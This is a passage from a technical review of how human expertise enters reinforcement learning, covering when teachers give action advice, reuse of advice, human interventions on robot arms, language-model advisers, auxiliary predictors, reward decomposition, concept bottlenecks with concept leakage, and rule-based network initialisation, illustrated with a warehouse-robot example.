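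$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a)$$

The teacher advises when this gap exceeds a threshold and some budget remains. Suppose that a fall down the stairs now carries a penalty of 50 instead of 10, and that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. On open floor, a wrong turn only causes a short detour, so the best move is worth 10 and the worst 9.8, which gives an importance of 0.2. Beside the stairwell, the best move is worth 10 and the worst −50, so the importance is 60. With a threshold of 1, all 20 pieces of advice go to the squares around the stairwell.

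The measure doesn't account for what the student already knows, so a robot that learned long ago to keep off the stairs still receives advice every time it passes them. Mistake correction, another of Torrey and Taylor's rules, avoids this waste. The student announces its intended move, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. The drawback is that the teacher has to check every move.

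### Letting the student ask

A teacher who watches the student must pay attention even when giving no advice, so in many newer methods the student asks for advice instead. The student then needs some way to recognize when it doesn't know what to do. A robot that stores its values in a table can count its visits to each state, but a robot that steers by camera has no such table and can't count visits this way.

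İlhan and colleagues replaced the count with random network distillation. The student has two extra neural networks that start with different random weights. One never changes, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the states the student trains on. The difference between their outputs shrinks for familiar kinds of state and stays large for unfamiliar ones. They used this method for three agents, none of them a designated teacher, that had to cover three landmarks on a grid. An agent in an unfamiliar state asked the others for advice, any agent familiar with that state could answer, and the asking agent followed the majority's advice.

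In other methods, the student asks for advice when it is uncertain, for instance when several copies of its output layer disagree about an action's value. But novelty and uncertainty both fade with practice, whether or not the student has learned the right thing. If the supervisor arrives an hour late, the robot may already have settled on a poor route, and it won't ask for advice about that route because it has practised it so often.

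To prevent this, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana trained the second network only on states in which the student had received advice (*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, 2020). A square then stays novel until the teacher has given advice there, however often the robot has crossed it. This gave a clear advantage when the teacher joined a quarter of the way through training.

In their experiments, the results also depended heavily on the size of the advice budget. Students trained for 100,000 steps in a small maze with pits, advised by a program with access to the shortest path. With a budget of 5,000, most rules for timing advice worked reasonably well, but asking at random did no better than having no teacher, because a student that follows the teacher only half the time rarely reaches the goal. With a budget of 50,000, early advising failed because the student spent half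 its training carrying out the teacher's moves and gathered too little experience of where its own choices led.

No simple rule for when to give advice was best in every game. In simplified Atari games, with advice on at most 50,000 of 1.5 million steps, students playing Asterix ended with a score of 11.3 without advice, 16.0 with random advising and 23.7 with early advising. In Breakout, early advising barely helped (59.8, against 54.1 without advice), while random advising reached 86.8. Students that asked for advice based on its novelty did well in both games, scoring 24.3 and 97.2, but Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the novelty threshold separately for each game, which somebody with only one robot to train can't do.

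A method called A7 sets its own threshold. Wei, Liu and colleagues, in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. A separate network learns to summarise states by predicting the summary of the next state from the current state and action. The student asks for advice when the current state's summary lies far enough from the average of all the states it has met, compared with other recent states. (The formula as printed is a dot product, which normally grows with similarity, so the paper leaves some doubt about which states trigger a request.)

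The table gives results for four of the eight test environments. Each score is the area under the learning curve, so a student that does well early scores higher than one that only catches up at the end. The teachers were trained agents.

| When the student asks | GridWorld | Freeway | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| At random, on half of the steps | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
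| At every step until the budget is gone | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| When the state is important | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| When it is uncertain, with reuse of old advice | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| When the advice would be novel | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| A7 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

In Qbert, most methods for deciding when to ask an expert for advice did worse than never asking. The method based on importance did worst, perhaps because Wei and colleagues computed importance from the student's action values instead of the teacher's, and the student's values mean little at the start of training.

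A7 came first in all eight environments, but better timing accounts for only part of its lead. It also imitates old advice and gives the student extra reward for advised moves, and results got worse when Wei and colleagues removed either the timing rule or these additions. Sometimes advice only made learning faster. In Freeway, students' best score was between 31 and 33 under every method, including no advice. Increasing the advice budget stopped helping at about 15,000 in Freeway and 25,000 in Qbert.

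### Using the same advice again

Most of these methods discard a piece of advice once the student has acted on it, although a teacher who says "left" probably means it for the next trip as well. The simplest remedy is for the student to keep following the advice for a few moves, as in Newtonian Action Advice. A student that uses a table can keep the advice for longer by recording it beside the state where it was given. In more complicated problems, the student has to judge which new situations the old advice fits.

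One solution is to imitate the teacher. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network on the advice collected so far to suggest actions when the teacher gave none. The network produces an answer for any image, even one unlike those the teacher advised on, so the student runs it several times with random parts of it switched off. If the outputs vary a lot, the state is probably unfamiliar, and the student follows its own policy instead. In three Atari games, this significantly improved learning even when the student had used its whole advice budget at the start.

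The alternative is to store each piece of advice and look it up later. In broad-persistent advising, the agent sorts states into clusters and applies a piece of advice to the whole cluster. The clusters can be very coarse. An earlier experiment with a household robot sorted all its camera images into four clusters.

In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with an encoder, a network that compresses the last 16 states into a list of numbers. They first trained it to predict a teacher's actions, so that situations calling for similar actions would get similar numbers. During learning, the agent compares its current situation with the stored ones, takes the five closest matches above a similarity threshold, and combines their actions by majority vote, or by averaging if actions are continuous.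 It uses the result only if the five agree well enough, and it relies less on stored advice as training continues.

Liang and Cruz tested the encoder with a simulated teacher who advised on half of all steps in four tasks: two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, a four-legged walking robot called Ant, and an Ant whose body speed was hidden from the agent. The encoder sped up early learning in all four tasks, most for the Ant with hidden speed. They show these gains only as learning curves.

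In the ordinary Ant task, searching for an exactly matching state never found one, so this method never reused advice. Clustering, which divided the Ant's possible states into just two groups, reused advice about 142,000 times, while the two encoders reused it about 120,000 and 127,000 times. Learning still started faster with the encoders, so the relevance of the advice evidently mattered more than the amount.

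Despite the speed-up, agents with the encoder lost reward in later episodes of the pole task with continuous actions, probably because averaging produced bad actions. For example, averaging an instruction to swerve left around a pillar with one to swerve right would steer the agent into the pillar. The agreement check should catch this, but the method is sensitive to its settings. With a lower similarity threshold, the Ant reused more advice and learned faster at first, but never settled on a good policy. Tightening the agreement check from 0.5 to 0.3 sharply reduced reuse.

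The encoder also does not judge whether advice is good. When 10% of the teacher's advice was wrong, the method performed worse, much as other methods did, since it can store and repeat a mistake as easily as a good suggestion. The comparison with clustering is also somewhat uneven, because the encoder had learned from many of the teacher's actions before training began. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the gain may come from this extra teaching.

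### People at the controls

All the teachers in these experiments were programs or trained agents, which never tire and answer instantly. A person who takes three seconds to answer would need about 42 hours to use up a budget of 50,000 answers. Experiments with people mostly involve robot arms. The person watches, takes hold of a controller when something is going wrong, and then lets go. Strictly speaking, this is demonstration and not advice, but it raises the same questions about when to step in and what the robot should learn from it.

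Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each intervention as a preference. When the operator overrides the arm, the program records both the operator's action and the one that the arm was about to take. Training then pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The strength of the pull depends on a gate between 0 and 1, which in states where the operator intervened learns to match

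$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. If the two actions look equally good, the gate is 0.5. If the operator's action looks better by 0.4 it is 0.60, and if the policy's current action looks better by 0.4 it is 0.40. The robot therefore listens less to old corrections once it seems to have found something better. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

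Mo and colleagues used their method, OHP-RL, to train a real robot arm on three tasks, then tested it without human help. The arm rang a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL, a leading method that stores the operator's corrections as ordinary training data, succeeded in 98%, 36% and 16%. SILRI, which partly imitates the corrections, did almost as well as OHP-RL with the sandbag, at 66%. But when the operator only steered the arm away from danger and didn't move it towards the goal, SILRI fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. Mo and colleagues report that their method needed less human effort than others, but they show this as falling curves and give no totals.

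Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the human effort in *UniIntervene*, training a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, people controlled the arm for 34.3% of all training steps, and for half of the steps on the towel task. Much of this work was needed because the arm was making no progress, rather than to prevent accidents.

UniIntervene takes over this part of the job. One network estimates how close the arm is to success, as a value V between 0 and 1. A second part adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

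$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big]$$

Here ΔV is the change in value at each of the last K steps, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose the value should rise by 0.02 per step but has stayed at 0.3 for five steps. Ignoring γ_r, the risk is 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07. The same pause at 0.9, close to success, gives a risk of only 0.01. A single bad step adds little to the risk, which is important because the value estimate often dips while an arm regrasps or lines something up.

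When the risk is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar failure and steers the arm towards a promising state that it reached afterwards. This is a form of advice reuse in which the stored advice is a state to return to.

People then had to control the arm for only 14.6% of the steps. Average success in the final tests rose from 81% to 88%, a relative gain that Deng and colleagues report as 8.6%. With 20 test trials per task, that is a rise from 81 to 88 successes out of 100, which could easily be chance. The reduction in human labour is much larger and appeared in every task. People are still needed for rare or dangerous failures that the memory doesn't cover.

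### Language models as teachers

A general-purpose AI model may be able to advise an agent on a task without being trained for that task. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text, to review recorded situations and the agent's action in each, and to suggest better actions. An extra training term, much like the one that worked best for Tholl and colleagues' network defender, then raises the probability of the suggested actions. It switches off wherever the agent already rates the suggested action highest, so that the policy doesn't become fixed on that action too early.

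The method, VARL, consulted the model three times per task, with 500 recorded moves each time. Two methods that used such a model to shape the reward needed 5,000 queries each. VARL performed about as well as those methods in two simulated tasks and better in a third. On a real robot arm, with no demonstrations, it learned to reach a target in about 3,000 interactions and to push a cube into place in 30,000 to 50,000.

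Wu and colleagues say that VARL leaves the best policy unchanged because it doesn't alter the reward. But while the extra term is active, it pulls the policy towards the model's suggestions, good or bad. The term disappears, usually after 30,000 of 500,000 steps, and this protects the final policy, as the fading advice weight does in PIES. Giving the advice too much weight lowered the success rate.

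Language models can also receive advice. Companies often offer their strongest models only as a service, so customers can't retrain them to do better at a particular job. A customer can instead train a small model to advise the stronger one. This reverses the usual teacher-student framework, because the teacher learns while the student stays unchanged. The teacher may also be much weaker than the student.

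*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The adviser either writes a suggestion or stays silent before each of the larger model's responses. After an imperfect attempt, another program proposes corrections to the adviser's decisions. Many of these corrections are sensible but don't improve the outcome. For example, if an agent always finds the right flights but sometimes guesses the passenger's ID number, advice to look up the number helps, but more detailed advice about searching for flights does not.

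To find the corrections worth learning from, the adviser estimates how probable the agent's actual response was with and without the advice. If the two estimates are close, the advice probably made little difference, and training skips that correction. Importance advising applies a similar filter, but it selects states where the action matters rather than moments where the advice matters. The table shows percent accuracy on 320 tasks that require an agent to use software tools over several turns.

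| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Small model, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The agent's own model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small model, trained on reward alone | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| The same, plus corrections chosen by ADVISD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The untrained adviser made both agents slightly worse. After training, this small model gave better advice than the much larger models gave themselves. Without further training, it also raised the average score on four other sets of tasks by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude.

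Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a small adviser on an agent's past failures. A strong model wrote a note on what had gone wrong in each failed attempt, and the notes were the basis for a fixed list of strategies and specific instructions. The agent then tried every strategy on every training question. A teacher model, given the correct answers and the results, picked the advice that would have helped most, and the adviser learned to make the same choice from the question alone. Human expertise enters through the graded answers, and no expert has to be present to give advice. People can read exactly what the adviser recommends, but the agent can ignore the advice, so it doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

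On 220 financial research questions, the adviser raised the share of grading criteria met by Samaya AI's own agent from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's high-effort setting reached 56.0%, so the adviser's main advantage was its lower price, $1.14 per question against $1.81. Nearly all of the benefit depended on specific instructions, such as covering every company named in the question. When Koyluoglu removed these instructions from the teacher model's advice in a separate test, the gain disappeared.

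General instructions like these didn't help a much smaller agent that shopped on a simulated website. It often bought the right product in the wrong size or colour, even when told to click every required option. Naming the exact buttons to click, such as "xx-large", raised its rate of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and the full advice raised it to 23.2%. The customer's request already included the sizes and colours, so a simple text-matching rule could have extracted them.

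## What do auxiliary predictors add, and do they explain the agent's choices?

Besides advising an agent on what to do, experts can choose what it must learn to predict. A supervisor worried about the stairwell might have the warehouse robot predict its risk of falling as well as its reward. An auxiliary predictor is the part of an agent that makes such an additional prediction.

An auxiliary predictor's forecast can be part of the reason for a robot's action only if the robot calculates its choice of action from that forecast. Suppose a screen on the robot reads "risk of falling: 10%" just before the robot swerves. A worker will naturally take the forecast as the reason for the swerve. The worker would be wrong if the predictor only shares the early layers of the policy's network to help those layers learn, or if it is a separate network whose output goes only to the screen. An engineer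 can test for this by changing the forecast and checking whether the action changes.

### Forecasts that help the agent learn

The early layers of a deep network turn a camera image into a summary, and the later layers turn the summary into action probabilities. When reward is sparse, the early layers learn very little from most experiences. An auxiliary task gives these layers something to learn at every step. Researchers have trained agents to predict the next reward, the depth of a scene, and, in the shooting game Doom, whether an enemy is in view. The Doom task requires some domain knowledge, because whoever designs it has to know that enemies matter.

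Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose a quantity that takes almost none, namely how close the agent is to the end of the episode. At step $i$ the correct answer is $i/N$, where $N$ is the average length of the last 100 episodes. If the robot's recent trials lasted 20 moves on average, the correct answer on the fifth move is 0.25. Training then minimises a combined loss:

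$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{TP}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of A3C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the second is the average squared error of the forecasts. Both terms train the shared layers. In preliminary tests, the agent learned less well with a weight of 1 than with 0.5, because training emphasized forecasting too much.

The forecasts clearly helped in the Atari games Q\*bert and CrazyClimber and in a simulated two-legged walking task. They made little difference in the other Atari games that Kartal and colleagues compared. In a two-player version of Pommerman, agents with the forecasts learned faster and learned better policies, both against an opponent that stood still and against one that followed expert rules. Each result comes from only three training runs.

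This kind of predictor doesn't explain anything the agent does. The policy doesn't use the forecast, so removing that output after training wouldn't change the robot's actions. The forecast is also ambiguous, since 0.9 could mean that the robot is about to deliver its load or about to fall down the stairs. Kartal and colleagues suggest combining it with the agent's estimate of future reward. If the episode is about to end and the expected reward is low, the agent is probably in trouble, which would be a good time to ask a teacher for help. They didn't test this, but the forecast would then affect what the agent does.

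### Forecasts made for the observer

An action value alone doesn't tell a worker whether the robot is avoiding the stairs or taking the shorter route. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover some of this information with influence predictors. These are separate networks, one for each source of reward, that learn from the same moves as the agent. The network for source $c$ learns

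$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward from that source alone and the bars remove its sign. The policy never uses these networks. When somebody asks why the robot went right instead of up, a program simulates both routes and averages each influence along them. It then turns the differences into a sentence, for example that going up leads through an area near the stairs.

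The maximum in the formula assumes that the robot will always make the move with the greatest influence. The stairs predictor therefore estimates how soon the robot could fall if it tried to, which can be very different from its actual risk of falling. With a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the influence of the stairs at the robot's starting square, four moves away, is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, even if the robot has learned to drive past the stairwell without ever falling in.

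Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the influences match the policy. For each action, they added the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, then picked the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong.

In a test of the explanations, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down around coloured objects, without knowing which objects were dangerous. After the first prediction, the program chose which objects were dangerous so that the prediction was always wrong. It then showed the agent's choice with one of three explanations or none, and the participants made two more predictions.

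| Explanation | Both later predictions correct | Participants whose comments called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence based on influences | 86% (18 of 21) | 81% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% (14 of 21) | 48% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% (12 of 19) | 32% |
| None | 55% (11 of 20) | – |

The sentences did significantly better than no explanation, but their lead over the other two explanations could be due to chance. They also identified the dangerous objects, which was the only fact participants needed. A note such as "it avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well without any predictors.

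### Forecasts that add up to the choice

Reward decomposition also separates the sources of reward, but it does so inside the agent. The designer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type. It then takes the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

An observer can see the parts as a row of bars for each action. Unlike influence predictors, the bars accurately explain why the agent prefers one action to another, because that preference is exactly the difference between the sums of the two actions' bars.

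Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such bars help people. Their 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six reward types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw reward bars after each decision. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the network's output. A third saw both, and a control group saw only the game.

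At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher on average than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but this comparison includes the group that saw both, so it doesn't show that bars alone are enough.

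The bars also showed large expected penalties for hitting friendly forts, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy and would never choose to hit a friend. The bars accurately reflected the agent's learned values, but those values did not match how it would act. It had learned them while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and kept them after exploration ended. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that these penalties were unrealistic.

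Participants also had to predict each decision before they saw it, and the explanations helped much less with this than with describing the agent. Accuracy didn't improve over the session in any group, and no group did better than guessing when the agent's choice was counterintuitive. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best, apparently because people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

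### Choosing through forecasts

Reward decomposition can explain a choice only in terms of rewards. The warehouse robot gets no reward or penalty for trip length itself, so the explanation would have no bar for it, although a worker would probably want to know how long the trip is. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) let experts choose any features and make the agent base its decisions on forecasts of them.

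Suppose the expert picks two features. One is 1 on every move until the trip ends, and the other is 1 if the robot falls down the stairs and 0 otherwise. Added up over a trip, they give the number of moves and whether the robot fell. A general value function forecasts such a total in the same way that an action value forecasts total reward:

$$Q_F(s,a) = F(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_F(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

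Here $F$ is the list of features, 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, and $\pi(s')$ is the action the agent's own policy would take next. A general value function for the stairs therefore forecasts how likely this robot is to fall, given how it actually drives. The influence predictors use a maximum in place of $\pi(s')$.

A second network, the combining function $C$, turns the forecasts into an action value, and the robot takes the action with the highest one:

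$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

The forecasts and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues handle this by training both networks towards targets from an older copy of the agent, which they update only occasionally. For a version that stores its values in tables, they prove that the policy converges to the best policy and the forecasts come close to the true values, provided the features are rich enough and the updates to the older copy are far enough apart.

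The robot is now in the middle column, one row below the stairwell's row, on its way to the loading bay. The floor is wet, so the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the stairwell if it drives past. Moving up leads past the stairwell and takes about 8 moves in total. Moving right leads around it at a safe distance and takes 10. If the combining function subtracts 0.5 for each expected move and 15 times the risk of falling, moving right loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 relative to moving up for the longer trip but gains 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 for the lower risk. The robot goes right because that action scores 0.5 higher.

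A contrastive explanation like this one shows why the robot preferred one action to another. Lin and colleagues call it sound if the contributions add up exactly to the difference in action value, which they always do when the weights are fixed. If the combining function is a neural network, the weight of a feature may change with the forecast. For example, the penalty for risk might be 150 times the risk squared, so that each extra percent matters more than the last. The method then averages the weight along a straight line between the two actions' forecasts. As the risk goes from 0 to 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 30 and averages 15, which again gives 15 × 0.1 = 1.5.

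Listing every contribution is tedious to read when there are dozens of features. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. For the robot, that set contains only the lower risk of falling.

Making decisions through forecasts didn't hurt performance in the tests. When landing a spacecraft or balancing a pole, agents that did this performed as well as standard agents and learned about as fast. In a strategy game called Tug of War, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game. A standard agent with the same narrow middle layer, but no forecasts to learn, never learned to play.

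Some of the explanations exposed mistakes. When the cart in the pole-balancing task was about to run off the right end of its track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation correctly cited the edge. At the left end, the agent also pushed left, toward the edge. The explanation showed that it was giving too much weight to the pole's angle and too little to the edge, probably because it had rarely been near the left edge in training. In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it was saving money for an attack in the top lane while its base in the bottom lane fell. It correctly predicted that a different purchase would defend the base, but it valued the attack more. Lin and colleagues interpreted these few cases themselves and ran no study with users.

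One objection is that hand-made features may leave out what matters. If the expert forgets to include collisions with people, the robot's explanations will never include them. Lin and colleagues reply that experts can often take suitable features straight from the task description, and that explanations without meaningful features have to rely on highlighted pixels, which are open to interpretation. But good performance doesn't show that the features are the right ones. An agent whose only feature is the reward can learn well, but its only forecast is then the ordinary action value, which doesn't explain the agent's choices.

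### Choosing through named concepts

Unlike general value functions, which predict the future, a concept bottleneck describes the present in terms such as "door open" or "stairwell to the left". One network, $g$, computes the concepts from the camera image, and another, $f$, chooses the action from the concepts alone, so the policy is $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses named relations between objects to reveal and correct an agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong. Ordinary deep agents scored well, and maps of the pixels that influenced them looked sensible, but they couldn't catch the ball when the opponent's paddle was hidden. The opponent's program always follows the ball, so an agent can play well by following the opponent. In the paper's own agents,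 a decision tree chose the action from relations such as the distance between the paddles, which made this reliance visible. An expert could then delete that relation, forcing the agent to use the ball. These agents matched or beat ordinary ones across nine Atari games, but they were given descriptions of the objects and didn't have to learn to recognise them.

When no such descriptions exist, somebody has to label the concepts. Earlier methods needed a label for every state the agent met in training, which can mean millions. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number in three ways. It spread the labelling over several rounds, because a better policy reaches new kinds of states. It skipped many states at random, because consecutive frames are almost identical. It also trained several copies of the concept network and requested labels where their predictions disagreed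 most. If three of five copies predict "open" and two predict "closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

| Task | Labels with LICORICE | Labels with no limit | Share of top reward when GPT-4o labels for LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, from images | 500 | 4 million | under 25% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 300 | 4 million | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 88% |
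| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | under 25% |

With correct labels, LICORICE reached nearly 100% of the top reward in all five tasks. These labels came from the games' own software, as a stand-in for a perfect human annotator, so the experiments don't test how well the method works with labels from tired or careless people. The results with GPT-4o show that bad labels can make the method fail. GPT-4o got 82% of the labels wrong in Boxing, but it is a 2024 model, and newer ones may well do better.

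Somebody also has to decide which concepts to include. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes keeping a concept if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. Without "stairwell to the left", for example, the robot might confuse the square beside the stairwell with the square above it. Moving left is worth −10 on the first and about 5.9 on the second. Their algorithm, DRS, selects a fixed number of concepts from a list of candidates to minimize this confusion.

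They also proved that if the action values of any two confused states differ by at most ε, the selection can reduce the agent's reward by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of only 0.1 allows a loss of 20, which is the whole range between the robot's best and worst possible results.

In practice DRS did better than the guarantee suggests. When it had to pick a quarter of the candidate concepts and the agent could recognise them perfectly, it beat the best of three simpler selection rules in four of five tasks. The margin ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in pole balancing, but DRS did poorly in Pong. It can only select from concepts that people or a language model supply.

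### Testing whether concepts cause actions

A bottleneck lets an expert change a concept by hand and see how the agent's policy responds. In the door task, Ye and colleagues showed that correcting the single concept "door open" was enough to correct the agent's action.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tested whether changing an agent's concepts changes its moves, using an agent that plays Go on a 7-by-7 board. An algorithm sorted the network's internal activity into 64 unnamed clusters, which served as the concepts, and a new policy chose each move from the cluster number alone. Pravetz replaced the cluster with a different one 2,500 times, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of cases.

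This figure is weak evidence because the policy receives only the cluster number, which could hardly fail to affect the move. In a more informative experiment, Pravetz replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular cluster was active. Doing this for the most common cluster, active in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate only from 100% to 90.6%. Doing it for another cluster, active in just 15.4% of positions, lowered the win rate to 51.8%, so how often a cluster appears is not a reliable guide to its importance.

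*Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports a similar test with a team of agents in a combat game. Fixing any one of three learned concepts at 0 or 1 reduced the win rate from 100% to between 0% and 70%, though each figure comes from only ten games.

A concept can therefore cause an action and still mean nothing to a person. Pravetz's clusters have no names, and rerunning the clustering with a different random start divides the positions quite differently. The method also failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the agent's score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. The right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, which the clusters apparently didn't capture.

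### What else gets through the bottleneck

Named concepts may also carry more information than their names suggest. A concept network usually gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose the robot's network gives 0.91 for "stairwell to the left" when the aisle ahead is clear and 0.93 when a person is standing in it. Anyone reading the screen would take both as yes, but the network that chooses the robot's actions can learn to brake at 0.93. The screen would then show the stairwell as the reason for braking, even though the robot braked because of the person.

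Concept leakage occurs when a concept carries information beyond what its own correct label would provide. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes between leakage about another concept and leakage about the final answer. Some designs deliberately add a side channel around the concepts to improve accuracy.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly hurt performance. Even accurate concepts can leak. One warning sign is accuracy above the best that the true concepts would allow, which is how *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage. Leakage also undermines correction by hand. If a worker overwrites 0.93 with 1, the correction removes the hidden signal about the person and can make the robot's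 choice worse.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether image classifiers rely on their concepts by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the models. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than guessing. Models that round each concept to yes or no did fall to about that level. But one popular design, which passes on continuous numbers, remained almost as accurate as before, even though its concepts had become meaningless.

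In these tests, rounding therefore closes most of the gap. Keeping the final task from shaping the concepts also helps, because reward that trains the whole network at once can push useful extra information into the concept numbers. LICORICE trains its concept network on labels alone and freezes it while the agent learns from reward. Lin and colleagues likewise don't let reward change their forecasts. A continuous number can still carry extra information by accident, so neither step rules out leakage, but both remove the main incentive for it.

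Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model limited to such a list will make avoidable errors. He would accept some leakage as long as the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and he shows that training can encourage this. If "person ahead" is missing from the robot's list, it is better for the robot to brake because of leakage than not to brake at all.

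He also says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This seems too strong for models that round, because their choice depends only on a list of yes-or-no answers. An observer can see everything that went into the choice, even if it is a bad one. When the strict robot fails to brake, its list shows that it has no concept for people, and an engineer can add one. The leaky robot brakes, so the gap in its list may go unnoticed until somebody rounds the numbers.

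## Can experts give the agent rules and reasons instead of single actions?

With a concept bottleneck, an expert decides what the robot has to recognise, but the robot still works out by itself what to do about it. With a rule, the expert decides both. The rule "If you are in the top row, go left" applies to every square in the row, whereas a supervisor who advises single actions has to repeat "left" on each one. People can also read rules, so an agent built from them might be easier to understand, at least until it starts to learn.

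### Turning an expert's rules into a network

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, put an expert's rules into the agent's network before training. The expert writes a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks in which every branch ends in an action. A program converts the tree into a neural network called a ProLoNet, and the agent then learns from reward as usual.

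Each check becomes a node that gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - c)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the agent's inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each input, and $c$ is a threshold. As before, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the node switches from no to yes.

Suppose the expert's whole tree is "if you are in the top row, go left; otherwise, go up". From its usual starting square, the robot would drive up the middle column, pass just to the right of the stairwell, and reach the loading bay in ten moves. Its inputs are its row, counted from the bottom, and its column, counted from the left. The program gives the row a weight of 1 and the column a weight of 0, and the expert sets the threshold at 6.5, between the sixth row and the seventh, which is the top row. With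 α at 4, the node outputs σ(4 × 0.5) = 0.88 in the top row and σ(4 × −0.5) = 0.12 in the row below.

Each action at the end of a branch becomes a leaf, a list with a 1 for that action and 0s for the rest. The network multiplies each leaf by the probability of reaching it and adds up the results. In the top row this gives 0.88 for left, 0.12 for up, and 0 for right and down. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.44, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18.

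At first, the robot would obey the rule and go left only 35% of the time, with α at 1, its starting value in the experiments. Silva and Gombolay include the softmax in their description but omit it from their worked example, which makes the rule look more decisive than it is. The rule is deliberately loose because a robot that always obeyed it would never find out whether something else works better.

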